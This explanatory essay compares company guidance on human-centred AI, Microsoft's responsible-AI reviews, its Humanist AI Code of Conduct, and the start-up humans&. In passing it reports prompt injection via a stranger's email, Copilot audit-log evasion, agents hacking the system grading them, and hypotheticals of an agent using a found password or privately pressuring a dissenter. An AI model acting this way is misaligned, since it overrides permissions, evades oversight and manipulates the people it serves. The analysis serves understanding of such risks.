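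Apple insists most firmly on user control. In its 2019 interface guidelines, as quoted by Shneiderman, people, not apps, are in control, and apps should give users "complete, fine-grained control over their work". These rules are for apps in general and suit a photo editor well. It is hard to see how they would apply to software that takes two hundred steps on its own, because a user who controls every step in detail might as well do the job herself.

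### Guidance for AI agents

Microsoft's team tested its guidelines on features such as autocomplete, shopping recommendations and email filters. Most of these make a suggestion and wait, so the user can dismiss an unwanted one at a glance. An AI agent may finish the job before the user looks. The guideline on easy dismissal still applies to agents, and the office agent that answered "stop talking" with a private message about feedback would fail it. But the list omits showing progress through a long task, which Shneiderman's interface principles include.

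Google PAIR has updated its guidebook more than once. It did so in May 2021, and the notice for a later Google developer session, *People-centered AI*, offers advice on generative AI from a "recently updated" version. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025) reproduces five newer principles. The most relevant to agents is to "design for the appropriate level of user autonomy". Google wants designers to know when people are willing to delegate a task, how they can control the AI while it works, and when to leave them in full control.

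This treats delegation as normal and is a better starting point for agents than a choice between automating and augmenting, but it is vaguer than the older advice. The five principles don't mention previews, undo, or the approval before irreversible actions that Singapore's governance framework recommends. One of the five concerns safety, which Google advises teams to treat as "an evolving endeavor", with safeguards for different levels of risk. A designer would struggle to find a product that broke this principle, and Microsoft's team might well have rejected it, as it did "build trust".

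Apple's researchers are also studying agents, in papers such as *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*. This research may shape later guidance, but it doesn't yet give developers specific design instructions, such as where to put an approval button.

### What happens when designers follow the advice

The best experimental evidence on Microsoft's guidelines concerns AI products from a few years ago. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021) describes 18 experiments, one for each guideline, with 1,043 participants randomly assigned to them, or about 58 per experiment. Each participant read two short descriptions of an AI product in random order, one in which the product followed the guideline and one in which it broke it. The researchers also had some participants read about an AI that worked well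 and others about one that worked less well.

In the 16 experiments that the paper counts as successful, participants generally rated the product that followed the guideline as more useful and better to use. These comparisons used random assignment, so they are stronger evidence than most claims about human-centred AI have. But the participants only read about the products and never used them. It is unsurprising that they preferred a program that lets people fix its mistakes to one that doesn't, since almost anyone reading the two descriptions would.

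The quality of the AI substantially changed the effect of only one guideline, the one about learning from the user's behaviour. For the others, following the guideline seems to have improved people's opinion of a poor system about as much as their opinion of a good one. People are right to think better of a product because it has a correction button that works, but a pleasant manner or a plausible explanation may lead them to rely on a system that is often wrong. Ratings of a written description don't show which of these caused the improvement.

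Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, studied how people use Google's guidebook at work. They interviewed 31 designers, UX researchers and product managers from 23 teams at 14 organisations. Sixteen worked for Google, and all 31 had already used the guidebook, so the study provides little evidence about people who looked at it and gave up. Two of the authors had helped develop guidelines of this kind, but they didn't conduct the interviews.

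Besides designing screens with the guidebook, the practitioners used it to teach themselves, and one gave a talk based on it to 60 to 80 colleagues. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidelines, using Google's as a benchmark. Several people cited the guidebook to win arguments, because a recommendation backed by a published principle is more persuasive than a designer's opinion.

The guidance also helped some teams discover that they were solving the wrong problem. One group of data scientists had been predicting when a search engine would finish loading all its results, but user research showed that people only cared about the first three. Five participants said the guidance had helped them judge whether a problem needed AI at all. But another said most of the projects they received were "pre-baked with machine learning", so there was rarely a chance to ask whether to use it.

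The chapter on explainability and trust came up most often in the interviews. Some people who mentioned trust meant that users couldn't tell what the system did, and others meant that users didn't believe it would work. A few were talking about systems whose output was biased or wrong. Users were right to distrust those systems, and a designer who removed their distrust with a better explanation would have made things worse.

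Practitioners often saw their products improve after following the guidebook. To measure the improvement, they mostly mentioned using adoption, satisfaction, engagement, task completion rates and the time taken to resolve a problem. Several found it hard to measure at all. These metrics are reasonable for judging whether people like a product and can use it, but they don't measure the harm it does.

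### Where usability and harm part company

Some of the guidelines could still reduce harm. Users who can easily dismiss a bad suggestion are less likely to act on it, and those who can easily correct an error may stop it from spreading. Knowing how often the system fails should help them decide when to check its output. These benefits depend on users noticing a mistake in time to fix it, and are greatest when the mistake would hurt the users themselves.

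The person an AI system harms is often not its user. One design manager in the interviews worked on software that screens job applicants, and said that after reading the guidebook the team had given users many explanations and "a lot of control". Those users are presumably recruiters, so an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects gets neither, however well the team followed the advice.

Other guidelines can serve the company at the user's expense. In the Microsoft study, one evaluator credited a social network with good timing because it notified people who hadn't opened it for a while that there was something new to explore. Another credited a shop with relevance because it displayed accessories and games beside a console. Both products followed their respective guidelines, but the timing guideline doesn't cover whether lapsed users were better off for coming back.

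Amershi and colleagues write that they only begin to touch on fairness and ethics, and that a system can match social norms and avoid social biases but still seriously affect people's lives or livelihoods. They also expect that areas such as robotic surgery, finance and partly self-driving cars may need their own guidelines.

None of Microsoft's 18 guidelines can help a company decide against building a product, because the team kept only advice that an evaluator can check in an interface, and by then the product exists. Google goes further. It lists cases where AI is unlikely to help and advises leaving alone any task that people say they don't want automated, but by "people" it mainly means prospective users. A landlord may welcome software that picks tenants by scanning their social media, while the strongest objections would come from the tenants. A designer who agrees with the tenants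 needs a person or group in the company with the authority to stop the project, such as an internal review board.

### Turning a guideline into a safety claim

Microsoft's guidelines make it clear which systems a claim covers. An evaluator can check whether a product has an easy way to correct mistakes before anyone knows how much harm it does, and the finding still stands if there is an accident later. The experiments also compare a product that follows a guideline with one that breaks it. But neither Microsoft's list nor Google's chapter includes a commitment to reduce any particular kind of harm, so an injury wouldn't contradict them.

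The gap could be filled with wording from Google's guidebook, which recommends that teams agree in advance to take a specific action if a measure of success crosses a "meaningful threshold". In Google's example, a running app's team checks its model if users reject more than 20% of the suggested playlists and routes. The company with the travel assistant could write that if more than 1 in 200 of the tickets the assistant buys without asking are for the wrong city or date, the assistant will have to ask every time. To learn whether asking helps, the company would randomly assign customers to two groups, have the assistant ask before buying in only one, and count the wrong tickets in both.

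Google leaves each team to choose its own threshold. A UX researcher who worked on speech recognition told Yildirim and colleagues that it would help to know what other teams had decided was "good enough" for launch.

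## Responsible-AI teams inside companies

A responsible-AI team is a company unit that writes internal rules on fairness, transparency, oversight and harm, and checks that product teams follow them. A product team that skips a required assessment breaks company rules, whereas a designer can ignore a guideline. Some responsible-AI teams can also hold back a release, so a designer who thinks a project will hurt people can take the objection to them.

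Microsoft (2022) released the second version of its *Responsible AI Standard* in June 2022. It has 17 goals under six headings: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. Most of the goals list steps that teams must take. The standard only recommends the 18 interaction guidelines from Microsoft's researchers. A team therefore has to assess its product's impact on society but does not have to give users an easy way to dismiss the product's suggestions.

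The phrase "human-centred AI" doesn't appear in the Standard, but it overlaps a good deal with "responsible AI", which Pyae found to be a recurring theme in definitions of human-centred AI.

### From impact assessment to release

Under the 2022 rules, a team fills in an impact assessment while it is still deciding what the product should be. The assessment records what the system is for, who will use it and how it could affect other people. Reviewers have to approve it before development starts, which is early enough for them to ask whether the product should be built at all. The team updates the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds a new intended use, and before each stage of release.

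The assessment also identifies products that need more scrutiny. Some uses are "restricted" and have special rules. Others are "sensitive", and the team must report them to a central unit, the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* defines a use as sensitive if it could foreseeably affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or undermine human rights. Software that decides who gets health care first would qualify, as would cameras in public places that could discourage people from assembling.

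Microsoft has since redesigned the Standard. It now has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for AI applications it gets from other companies and deploys. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and an automated system directs them to the requirements that apply. Microsoft has kept the sensitive-use review.

One product Microsoft reviewed is Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and does other office jobs in a user's Microsoft 365 account. It qualified because it can act as an agent, though Microsoft doesn't explain which of the three criteria this met. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products, identified the main risks as harmful content, inaccurate work and two kinds of manipulation. A user might trick the agent into ignoring its safety rules, or somebody else might hide instructions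 in material the agent reads. For example, a stranger's email might contain an instruction to forward the user's files.

The product team then tested Cowork for these weaknesses. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" but doesn't say higher than what. The team also added safeguards. Cowork can access only what its user can already access, warns the user about suspected hidden instructions, and refuses to assess individual employees' performance.

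The most important safeguard is that the user must approve any action that sends or changes something, unless she gave permission in her original instructions. This exception is convenient but risky. If a manager types "Move Thursday's meeting and email everyone", she has arguably approved an email she hasn't seen, to recipients Cowork will choose. She can't unsend the email if they include the wrong client.

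Microsoft gave Cowork to a limited group of customers in late March 2026 and released it generally in June. It also published a document for users on Cowork's intended uses and limits.

### What the oversight goal demands

One of the 17 goals in Microsoft's 2022 Standard is that every Microsoft AI system should support "informed human oversight and control". The team building a system first names the people who will run, oversee and repair it, then works out what they need from the screen, alerts and training material. These people must understand the system's purpose, how to interpret its behaviour, and when and how to override or interrupt it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output.

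The next step is the most demanding. The team must use a nearly finished version to test whether these people can carry out each oversight task in realistic conditions, and it must define what result is good enough for release. For Cowork, researchers might watch 40 office workers clear their inboxes with the agent's help, and arrange for it to attach the wrong file to one of each worker's replies. If the team had decided that at least 36 workers should catch the mistake before approving the email, and only 25 did, the approval step would have failed even though its button worked.

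This test is a much better check on human control than looking for a stop button. A similar test with ordinary pilots would probably have shown Boeing that crews didn't know how to switch off the flight software in the 737 MAX.

Another goal covers failures that nobody predicted. The team must record how long it would take to withdraw the whole system everywhere, or to turn off a single feature. This gives Microsoft some control over a product after release, though it doesn't help a user whose confidential file has already gone to a competitor.

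### How binding the rules are

If a product fails the oversight test, Microsoft requires the team to consult its reviewers and, for a sensitive use, the Office of Responsible AI. The team must then write a plan for managing the gap until it can close it. The plan could be to delay the release or to launch with a warning. The team has similar leeway if evidence shows that a system doesn't work for one of its intended uses. It can discontinue the system, fix the problem, or stop advertising that use and warn existing customers.

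Some of the rules are firmer. A reviewer can stop a project before development by refusing to approve the impact assessment. Under the new Standard, Microsoft can't deploy another company's AI application for a restricted use. Teams also set their own limits. The team that runs a sales and support agent on Microsoft's website halts deployment if the agent misses the team's quality targets in automated tests.

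Leeway to approve a product that misses a target can be reasonable, because a rule that blocked every such product would encourage teams to set easy targets. But when reviewers have that leeway, it's important to know how often they say no.

Microsoft reports more than 450 sensitive-use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. The sensitive-use team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, so nearly a quarter came in the latest year. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or other autonomous features for office work. Microsoft doesn't say alongside these figures how many products the reviewers rejected, delayed or changed, and the totals would be the same if they had approved everything. Stanford's ethics panel was more open in its first year, when it reported that it had eventually supported all 41 proposals.

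### IBM's promise to augment people

*Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023), a position paper from a group set up under IBM's AI Ethics Board, states that IBM designs all its AI systems to augment human intelligence, not replace it. It says the systems should support people and not operate as "completely separate, autonomous entities".

Unlike Microsoft's Standard, the paper uses the phrase "human-centred AI", as a heading for IBM's research on how people respond to AI and work with it. In one set of experiments under that heading, a person and a language model worked on a design together. IBM stresses that the person stayed "firmly in control" of the creative goals and the conversation. The paper also cites Shneiderman's argument that more autonomy for the machine needn't mean less for the person, and adds that in complex work, control may pass between them from moment to moment.

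Read strictly, this principle would rule out systems that Microsoft allows after a review. But how much it rules out depends largely on the word "completely", since an agent that works alone all week and reports on Friday isn't completely separate from people. IBM's *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI* is also only a set of recommendations, the first of which is to use AI to augment people and not to operate independently of them. On the same page, IBM advertises a product for building AI agents and automating repetitive tasks. The product is compatible with the recommendation, because a person can direct an agent that does her repetitive work, but the principle evidently rules out less than it first appears to.

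IBM also acknowledges that augmenting one worker can leave a colleague with nothing to do. An AI assistant that helps a lawyer draft contracts in minutes augments her work, but the paralegal who used to draft them may lose his job. People may also misjudge which work AI can automate. In an IBM study of data science teams, employees thought their own work was too complex to automate but tended to believe that AI could take over other people's.

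Microsoft reports the effect of its website agent more bluntly: fewer customer chats now need a human.

### What practitioners and researchers pay attention to

Unlike IBM, the practitioners in Pyae's survey didn't put human control first. They disagreed about it, and Pyae takes this as a sign that they differ over how much oversight is best. "Stakeholder engagement", which includes consulting affected communities, averaged 5.07 out of 7 and was in the lowest of the four tiers.

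Safety isn't one of the 26 attributes and appears only in the definitions of some of them, such as "human needs" and "human well-being". Pyae recruited respondents through email, social media and messaging apps, and their knowledge of AI ranged from basic to expert. The survey is a rough guide to what technologists associate with the phrase and doesn't show what they do at work.

Academic research under these labels also concentrates on certain harms. Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*, searched four conferences for papers that used any of the three terms, and kept 164 of the 190 they read. They identified six themes in these papers, of which governance, fairness and explainability dominate. The other three are human flourishing, privacy and security, and the two conferences that specialise in AI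 ethics rarely publish papers on them under these labels.

So a researcher in this field is more likely to ask whether hiring software rejects too many women than whether a thief could use it to steal applicants' details. Misalignment is not one of Tahaei and colleagues' six themes. They point to earlier evidence that ordinary users may care more about safety and privacy than about fairness, and they worry that the field's current emphasis could leave it unprepared for unforeseen effects of AI.

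The review covers only papers that use the label "human-centred", "ethical" or "responsible", at four conferences, up to May 2023. Much of the work on privacy and security probably appears elsewhere under other names, so the review is evidence of what people study under these labels, not of what AI researchers neglect in general.

Microsoft's 2022 Standard has a similar balance, with eight pages on fairness and one on privacy and security. That one page mostly refers teams to separate company policies, so its length is a poor guide to how seriously Microsoft takes the subject. Microsoft's focus has also shifted since 2022. The risks in Cowork's review were mainly attacks and mistakes. A new policy on sensitive interactions requires teams to prevent human-like behaviour in some conversational products and to help users avoid emotional entanglement. Shneiderman would presumably welcome these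 requirements.

### How frontier safety frameworks differ

A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for its most advanced models. It sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes what the company will do if a model reaches one. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, first published in February 2025, covers capabilities that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale.

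A responsible-AI review usually starts with a product and the people it might affect, while a frontier framework starts with what a model can do. If a company built a chatbot to answer employees' questions about parental leave, the responsible-AI team would ask whether it gives wrong answers, or worse answers in some languages. The people applying the frontier framework would ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, which would matter even if nobody had built the chatbot.

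In its transparency report, Microsoft describes the framework in terms of capabilities and doesn't call it human-centred. The phrase would fit awkwardly, because a model may be entirely under human control and still help the person controlling it commit terrorism.

The framework also covers loss of human control over AI. Microsoft writes in one place that it updated the framework in the past year to address this risk, and in another that the changes don't reflect shifts in operational policy. Both statements could be true if Microsoft was already tracking the risk and the update only tells the public how, in which case the update adds no protection.

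Microsoft is starting to merge the two kinds of rule. Its new Standard includes frontier-model requirements that lead teams to the same expectations as the framework.

### What outsiders can check

Microsoft's 2022 Standard requires an impact assessment for every Microsoft AI system. It lists fairly specific harms, including worse service for some groups, unfair decisions about loans, jobs or housing, demeaning output, unreliable behaviour and too much trust in the machine. Microsoft doesn't claim that a review makes products safer by any particular amount. Each team sets its own release criteria, and missing one would be evidence against the product, but outsiders don't normally see when that happens.

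People outside Microsoft can check some things. A customer can test whether Cowork asks before it sends an email. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have agreements to test Microsoft's models. Microsoft also has certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for nine products, including its main office assistant. This standard, like ISO's standard for human-centred design, covers how an organisation works, so a certificate doesn't show that users notice Cowork's mistakes.

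Independent researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the official audit log, a fault that Microsoft's own checks had evidently missed. Administrators use that log to see what people and software have done, so the fault directly undermined human oversight. Microsoft searched over 90 million other security records, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault, and fixed it.

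The published figures don't show how the 450 reviews went. To show how far its rules constrain teams, Microsoft could let an auditor pick 20 reviews at random and publish whether each team set its release criteria before testing, whether the product met them, and what happened if it didn't.

Outsiders would need more data to tell whether the launch criteria reduce harm. Microsoft already publishes a breakdown of reported security and safety cases by type, and 13% of the 2025 cases were "AI-derived harm". If it also broke the cases down by product, outsiders could compare products that met their criteria at launch with similar products that Microsoft released with only a plan to meet them later. If both groups caused about the same amount of harm, the criteria were probably measuring the wrong things.

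## Companies that call frontier AI human-centred, and the charge of branding

Microsoft AI, the division that trains Microsoft's own models, has "Humanist Superintelligence" as the headline of its home page, although Microsoft doesn't describe its framework for dangerous capabilities as human-centred. A much smaller company, humans&, raised about $480 million in January 2026 as a "human-centric" laboratory. Both work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems currently possible, and both say they want to help people, not replace them. Microsoft AI promises to limit what its systems do on their own, while humans& promises to train systems that work well with groups of people, which doesn't limit the systems' autonomy. Critics suspect that both are using an attractive name for what AI companies do anyway.

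### What Suleyman promises

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, runs Microsoft AI and announced its superintelligence team in November 2025. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human performance at every kind of task. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) instead proposes very advanced systems that work on specific problems, have limited autonomy and stay under human control. It puts avoiding harm ahead of accelerating.

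Suleyman begins by admitting that nobody he has met, including safety researchers, has a reassuring answer to how people would control a system designed to keep getting smarter than them. People would have to keep securing the system as it changed, and every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He doesn't conclude that Microsoft should stop, because he thinks developers can get almost all the benefits from systems with narrower jobs and less freedom. He accepts that competitors with less safe models might move faster.

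Suleyman puts particular weight on containment. According to NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*, he defined this in January 2026 as the ability to set boundaries on an AI system, restrict its agency and enforce the restrictions. Alignment means making the system share human values. Suleyman wants containment first, because he sees alignment without enforceable limits as just "asking nicely".

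Much also depends on whether Suleyman is right that a series of specialised systems would be easier to contain and align than one system that can do everything. His example is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's software for medical diagnosis. It solved 85% of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against about 20% for doctors, although the doctors in Microsoft's study had to work without colleagues or reference books.

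That is plausible for software that has only learned to read X-rays, since it can't write emails at all. But MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, which directs general-purpose language models through the steps of a diagnosis, and those models can write misleading emails. So MAI-DxO isn't a specialised system, even though diagnosis is a specialised job. A truly specialised system could also be dangerous within its own field. One that surpassed every human virologist might be able to design a new virus as well as a vaccine.

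The first application in Suleyman's essay, an AI companion for everyone, isn't specialised either. It would help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported, which covers most of life. He adds that the companion should support human connection and push back when that is in the user's interest. Those are good aims, but they don't make the companion domain-specific.

Suleyman's confidence also varies within the essay. He promises AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box", but a few sentences later he expresses the much more plausible hope that restrictions on autonomy will avoid "some of the risks".

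### From the promise to a code of conduct

In the superintelligence team's first recruiting notice, *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025), Suleyman repeated the promise and listed five hiring areas: pre-training, post-training, multimodal models, infrastructure and products. The list had no separate entry for safety or containment. This is weak evidence that the team gave control no special attention, because a lot of safety work takes place in post-training, when developers adjust the behaviour of a model that has already learned from its main body of data.

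In September 2026 the division published a more substantial document, a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) describes it as a training manual that covers how Microsoft AI develops its own MAI models and how it intends them to behave. The Code ranks above the policies of the operator (the business that deploys a model), which rank above the user's instructions. Operators and users can customise a model, but they can't override two sets of rules.

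The first set, the Absolute Constraints, prohibits help with weapons of mass harm, offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation, mass surveillance of civilians and child sexual abuse material, among other things. The Human Control Requirements are closer to what Suleyman means by "humanist". A model must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down, and must stay within the scope that people have authorised. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, the model also must not expand its own goals or hide its reasoning from reviewers, and it should fail a task rather than break a rule to complete it.

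Suppose an agent has to move a company's files to a new server by midnight but lacks permission to open one folder. It finds an administrator's password in an old document. Under the Code, it should leave the folder alone, miss the deadline and report what happened. Some customers would find this annoying, but the alternative can be much worse. Digital Trends mentions that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently hacked into the system grading them without being asked to.

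Microsoft also won't allow models to communicate in ways that people can't readily understand, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). This rule applies to messages between AI systems and to the chain of thought, the running notes that a model writes while it works through a problem. The aim is to let researchers or automated monitors follow what a model is doing. The rule could slow AI systems down, because exchanging strings of numbers might be faster than exchanging sentences. Even readable notes may leave out the real reason for a model's action.

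Most of these rules describe behaviour that Microsoft will try to train into a model, which is alignment by Suleyman's own distinction. A model that has learned to accept a shutdown is like a dog that has learned to stay in the garden. A fence would work even if the training failed. For a model, that could mean withholding passwords, cutting off internet access or ending every run after an hour. The rule on readable messages comes closest to a fence, because it helps people outside the model notice a problem and step in. Microsoft's internal rules and frontier framework may provide other safeguards of this kind, but both exist without the humanist label.

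Microsoft is also developing tests to go with the Code. InfoCom reports that the initial method identifies 15 basic behaviours, including transparency and support for people's autonomy, and breaks each into smaller characteristics that an evaluator can score. In one test, a user interrupts a file transfer, and the model should stop and leave the files it has already transferred where they are. In others, the model should make clear to a user who wants an emotional bond that it is an AI, and refuse to make a high-stakes personal decision for someone.

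These are sensible things to test, especially the file transfer, because a model can exceed its permissions even when it is only tidying up. But Microsoft generated the example conversations with one of its own models, and a model that gives the right answer in a conversation about a file transfer may behave differently when it has a real transfer to finish. Microsoft acknowledges that the behaviours can conflict and that nobody has settled how to measure human well-being.

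Microsoft hadn't trained its current models on the Code when it published the draft. It opened a six-week public consultation and plans to publish a revised version later in 2026. That version will guide development from 2027.

### What Microsoft AI has released

TechRadar reported that in June 2026 Suleyman announced seven new models under the label of humanist superintelligence. They included image, voice and transcription models, a coding model, and MAI-Thinking-1, the division's first reasoning model. He said Microsoft wanted to keep developers "building at the absolute frontier".

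Some of these fit his promise well. A transcription model, for example, has almost no autonomy. But companies that want to build general superintelligence sell transcription too, so the label isn't needed to explain the product. MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, fits less well. Like any competitor, Microsoft AI advertises it on its site for "the complex problems that matter most" and stresses its price and its results on a software engineering test.

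The site also advertises a coding model that works as an agent, and a security model that works with a group of AI agents to find and repair weaknesses in software. "Humanist" therefore doesn't exclude agents, even in groups. The Code permits authorised defensive security work, including writing a trial attack to show that a weakness is real. This seems reasonable because defenders need to know which weaknesses matter, but the same skill could do a lot of damage outside the authorised system.

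Microsoft applies the word "humanist" to more than models. *The Humanist Review*, a website with Microsoft's header, carries *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a conversation between Suleyman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

### humans& and training for collaboration

humans& had about 20 employees and was three months old when it announced its funding, which valued it at $4.48 billion. Its founders include Andi Peng, who had worked at Anthropic; Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He, who came from xAI; Georges Harik, the seventh employee of Google; and Noah Goodman, a Stanford professor.

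Peng's reason for leaving Anthropic shows most clearly what her new company opposes. She told the *New York Times* that Anthropic liked to highlight models that had worked alone for 8, 24 or 50 hours (quoted in Futurism's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His Top Priority*). "That was never my motivation," she said, explaining that she thinks of people and machines as complementary.

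humans& plans to change what a model learns from. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to them. According to Tom's Hardware Italia's *Humans& lavora a un modello AI per la collaborazione umana*, developers have mainly optimised current models for how much a user likes an answer and whether it is correct. humans& wants to train on long tasks in which several people and several AI systems interact. The model would plan, act, revise its plan and complete the task, while remembering the people involved and what they want.

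Zelikman's example is a company choosing a logo, which normally means getting everyone into a room. The model would instead ask each person what they think, as a curious colleague might, and help the group decide. He said the product might replace team software such as Slack or Google Docs. In January 2026 his company didn't yet have a commercial product.

All of this is compatible with a good deal of autonomy. Felicis, one of the investors, wrote that the company would create a long-term partner "able to plan and set goals like we do". Scale Venture Partners, another investor, described models that pursue long-term goals by helping users clarify what they want, proposing plans and negotiating trade-offs. These descriptions may be more ambitious than the founders' own. Still, both investors describe an AI agent, and an agent that can organise a project for a month probably has most of the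 skills it needs to work alone for 50 hours.

Ben Shneiderman, who has argued against such agents since 1997, appeared in the same *New York Times* article. Speaking about the wider movement, he said designers were adopting human-centred principles, and that these go back to "the fundamental principle of ensuring human control". He seems very unlikely to approve of software that sets its own goals. Xu, who accepts AI as a partner if people keep final authority, would probably view it more favourably.

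Training for collaboration also creates a risk that Peng's contrast with Anthropic doesn't address. Suppose the developers reward the model when a group reaches a decision and still seems happy with it a month later. In one such group, eleven people like a blue logo, but one designer thinks it looks like a competitor's. The model could learn to bring her objection to the group, which might save the company a lawsuit. It could also learn to message her privately until she gives in, because that is the quickest way to lasting agreement. The longer the model remembers people, the better it could become at either. humans& may well design its rewards to prevent this, but the term "human-centric" fits both outcomes equally well because both centre on people.

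### When a label is only branding

Some of the press was suspicious of both labels. Gizmodo called "humanist superintelligence" a slogan, and Futurism compared the founders of humans& to the wolf in *Little Red Riding Hood* in a headline. Neither outlet explained how to tell a slogan from a commitment.

A useful test treats a label as branding to the extent that it doesn't restrict what its user would otherwise do. A bakery that calls itself "local" gives up nothing if nobody outside the town has asked for its bread, but it gives up sales if it turns down a supermarket chain because the owner thinks a local bakery shouldn't supply one. For an AI company, the best evidence that the label is more than branding would be a product that the company declined, delayed or altered because of it.

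The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the label. Outsiders have to guess from the law, competitors' behaviour and the company's own earlier plans. A sincere person can also fail the test. If Suleyman would have built cautious systems whatever he called them, "humanist" is branding in this sense even though he means it. A label can also start to matter later, because a company that has made a public promise will be embarrassed to break it.

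Most of Microsoft's Absolute Constraints are uninformative by this test. The law already prohibits child sexual abuse material, and a large company has strong reasons to refuse to help terrorists, regardless of its views on humanism. The Human Control Requirements are more informative. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic's Claude training could have a 'disastrous impact'* quotes Suleyman saying, "We'll happily trade some autonomy for control." InfoCom likewise reports that Microsoft accepts that it may have to sacrifice generality, autonomy or capability. A company that really made this trade would sometimes sell a less useful agent than its competitors.

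So far the sacrifice is mostly a promise. A good example of an actual sacrifice would be an agent that Microsoft AI was ready to release but held back because people couldn't supervise it well enough. Suleyman's founding essay contains no such example, and the Code came too late to change the models Microsoft released in June. The general idea might still have influenced them, but that would be hard to prove.

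The ban on imitating consciousness is the Microsoft rule most likely to lose the company business. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* quotes the company as saying that training models to imitate consciousness-like states makes them harder to contain, control and align. Anthropic, by contrast, says it is uncertain whether its models have any moral status, and Suleyman strongly objects to training a model to expect that it might be conscious. A companion that seems to have feelings would probably keep many lonely users coming back, so the ban gives up some business in one of the markets Suleyman most wants to enter. But Microsoft's internal rules already restrict human-like behaviour in some products, so the humanist label may not be the reason for the ban.

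Microsoft also had a commercial reason to start the team. NDTV Profit notes that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had restricted what it could pursue until the two companies revised the deal in October 2025, a month before Suleyman's announcement. Microsoft had relied heavily on OpenAI's frontier models and needed its own, along with a reason for customers to want them. The Code applies only to MAI models. If Microsoft declined to build a highly autonomous agent but sold customers access to another company's, the label would change little except who supplied the agent.

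humans& is harder to judge because it had no product to decline or alter when it adopted the label. Its founders did make a choice, though. With their backgrounds, they could very likely have raised a similar amount to build a coding agent that works alone, and Peng left a company that was doing exactly that. To that extent the idea behind the label directed people and money away from something else. But choosing which product to build first isn't the same as ruling out the others. If the messaging software sells badly and a customer offers a fortune for an agent that works through the night, "human-centric" doesn't oblige the founders to refuse.

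### The scholarly critics and their targets

Several academic critics object to the idea of human-centred AI itself, and most of their objections would still apply if a company kept all its promises.

Mark Ryan, a philosopher of technology, criticises the assumptions about people behind the phrase "human-centred AI". In *We're Only Human After All* (2024), he counted more than 1,600 academic texts that use the approach and 27 universities with laboratories for human-centred AI. He draws on Michel Foucault, who argued that the modern idea of "man" is a recent invention and may not last. Ryan questions several assumptions, including that merging people with AI is desirable, that AI is the next step in continuous human progress, and that more human control will reduce harmful bias.

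Suleyman's essay clearly makes the assumption about progress that Ryan criticises. It describes 250 years in which intelligence and technology raised life expectancy from 30 to 75, then presents AI as the next phase of the same journey. This makes declining to build superintelligence seem like declining antibiotics. Ryan's criticism is useful here because the essay is supposed to be about which kind of AI to choose, and the story makes one option seem almost inevitable. His point about bias is also sound, since a prejudiced recruiter with full control of her software can use it to reject the same people faster. But neither point shows that a stop button is useless, because someone who doubts the whole story of progress may still want to be able to switch the machine off.

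In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest argues that AI is a relationship between people and technology in which artefacts appear to do some of people's mental work. On this view even the alarm clock belongs in the discussion, because it replaced the knocker-upper, who walked the streets waking factory workers. If all AI involves human thought, "human-centred" can't distinguish one kind of AI from another, and Microsoft and humans& convey little by using such words.

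Guest therefore sorts the effects on people's mental work into replacement (neutral), enhancement (beneficial) and displacement (harmful). A single product could cause all three. If the collaboration software that humans& proposes took minutes that nobody wanted to take, that would probably be replacement. If it helped a shy colleague make a good argument, that would be enhancement. If the team gradually lost the ability to settle disagreements without it, that looks like displacement.

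Classifying software this way is more informative than asking whether it is human-centred. But "harmful" and "beneficial" are built into the categories, so somebody has to find out how a system affects people before classifying it. The scheme is good for reporting a study's results, but it can't replace the study. A company could also describe almost any planned product as enhancement, much as companies already do with "augmentation".

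Tanja Kubes, who works in feminist technology studies, asks whose interests a human-centred system puts at the centre. Suleyman's statement that "Humans matter more than AI" settles a conflict between a person and a machine, but most conflicts over AI are between people. Microsoft's Code settles some of those by ranking the operator's policies above the user's instructions, so a bank that deploys a chatbot will usually get its way over a customer, within the limits of the Code. There is a practical case for this, since a business has to be able to rely on its own software, but it means the customer isn't quite at the centre.

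The question is just as awkward for humans&. Tom's Hardware Italia reports that the company's model is meant to understand each person's skills, motivations and needs and balance them for the collective good. Suppose a manager wants everyone back in the office and most of her staff want to stay at home. Their employer pays for the software, and the manager's superiors decide whether to renew the contract. Even if the developers try to be fair, somebody has to decide what the collective good is here, and the staff have less influence over humans& than their employer does.

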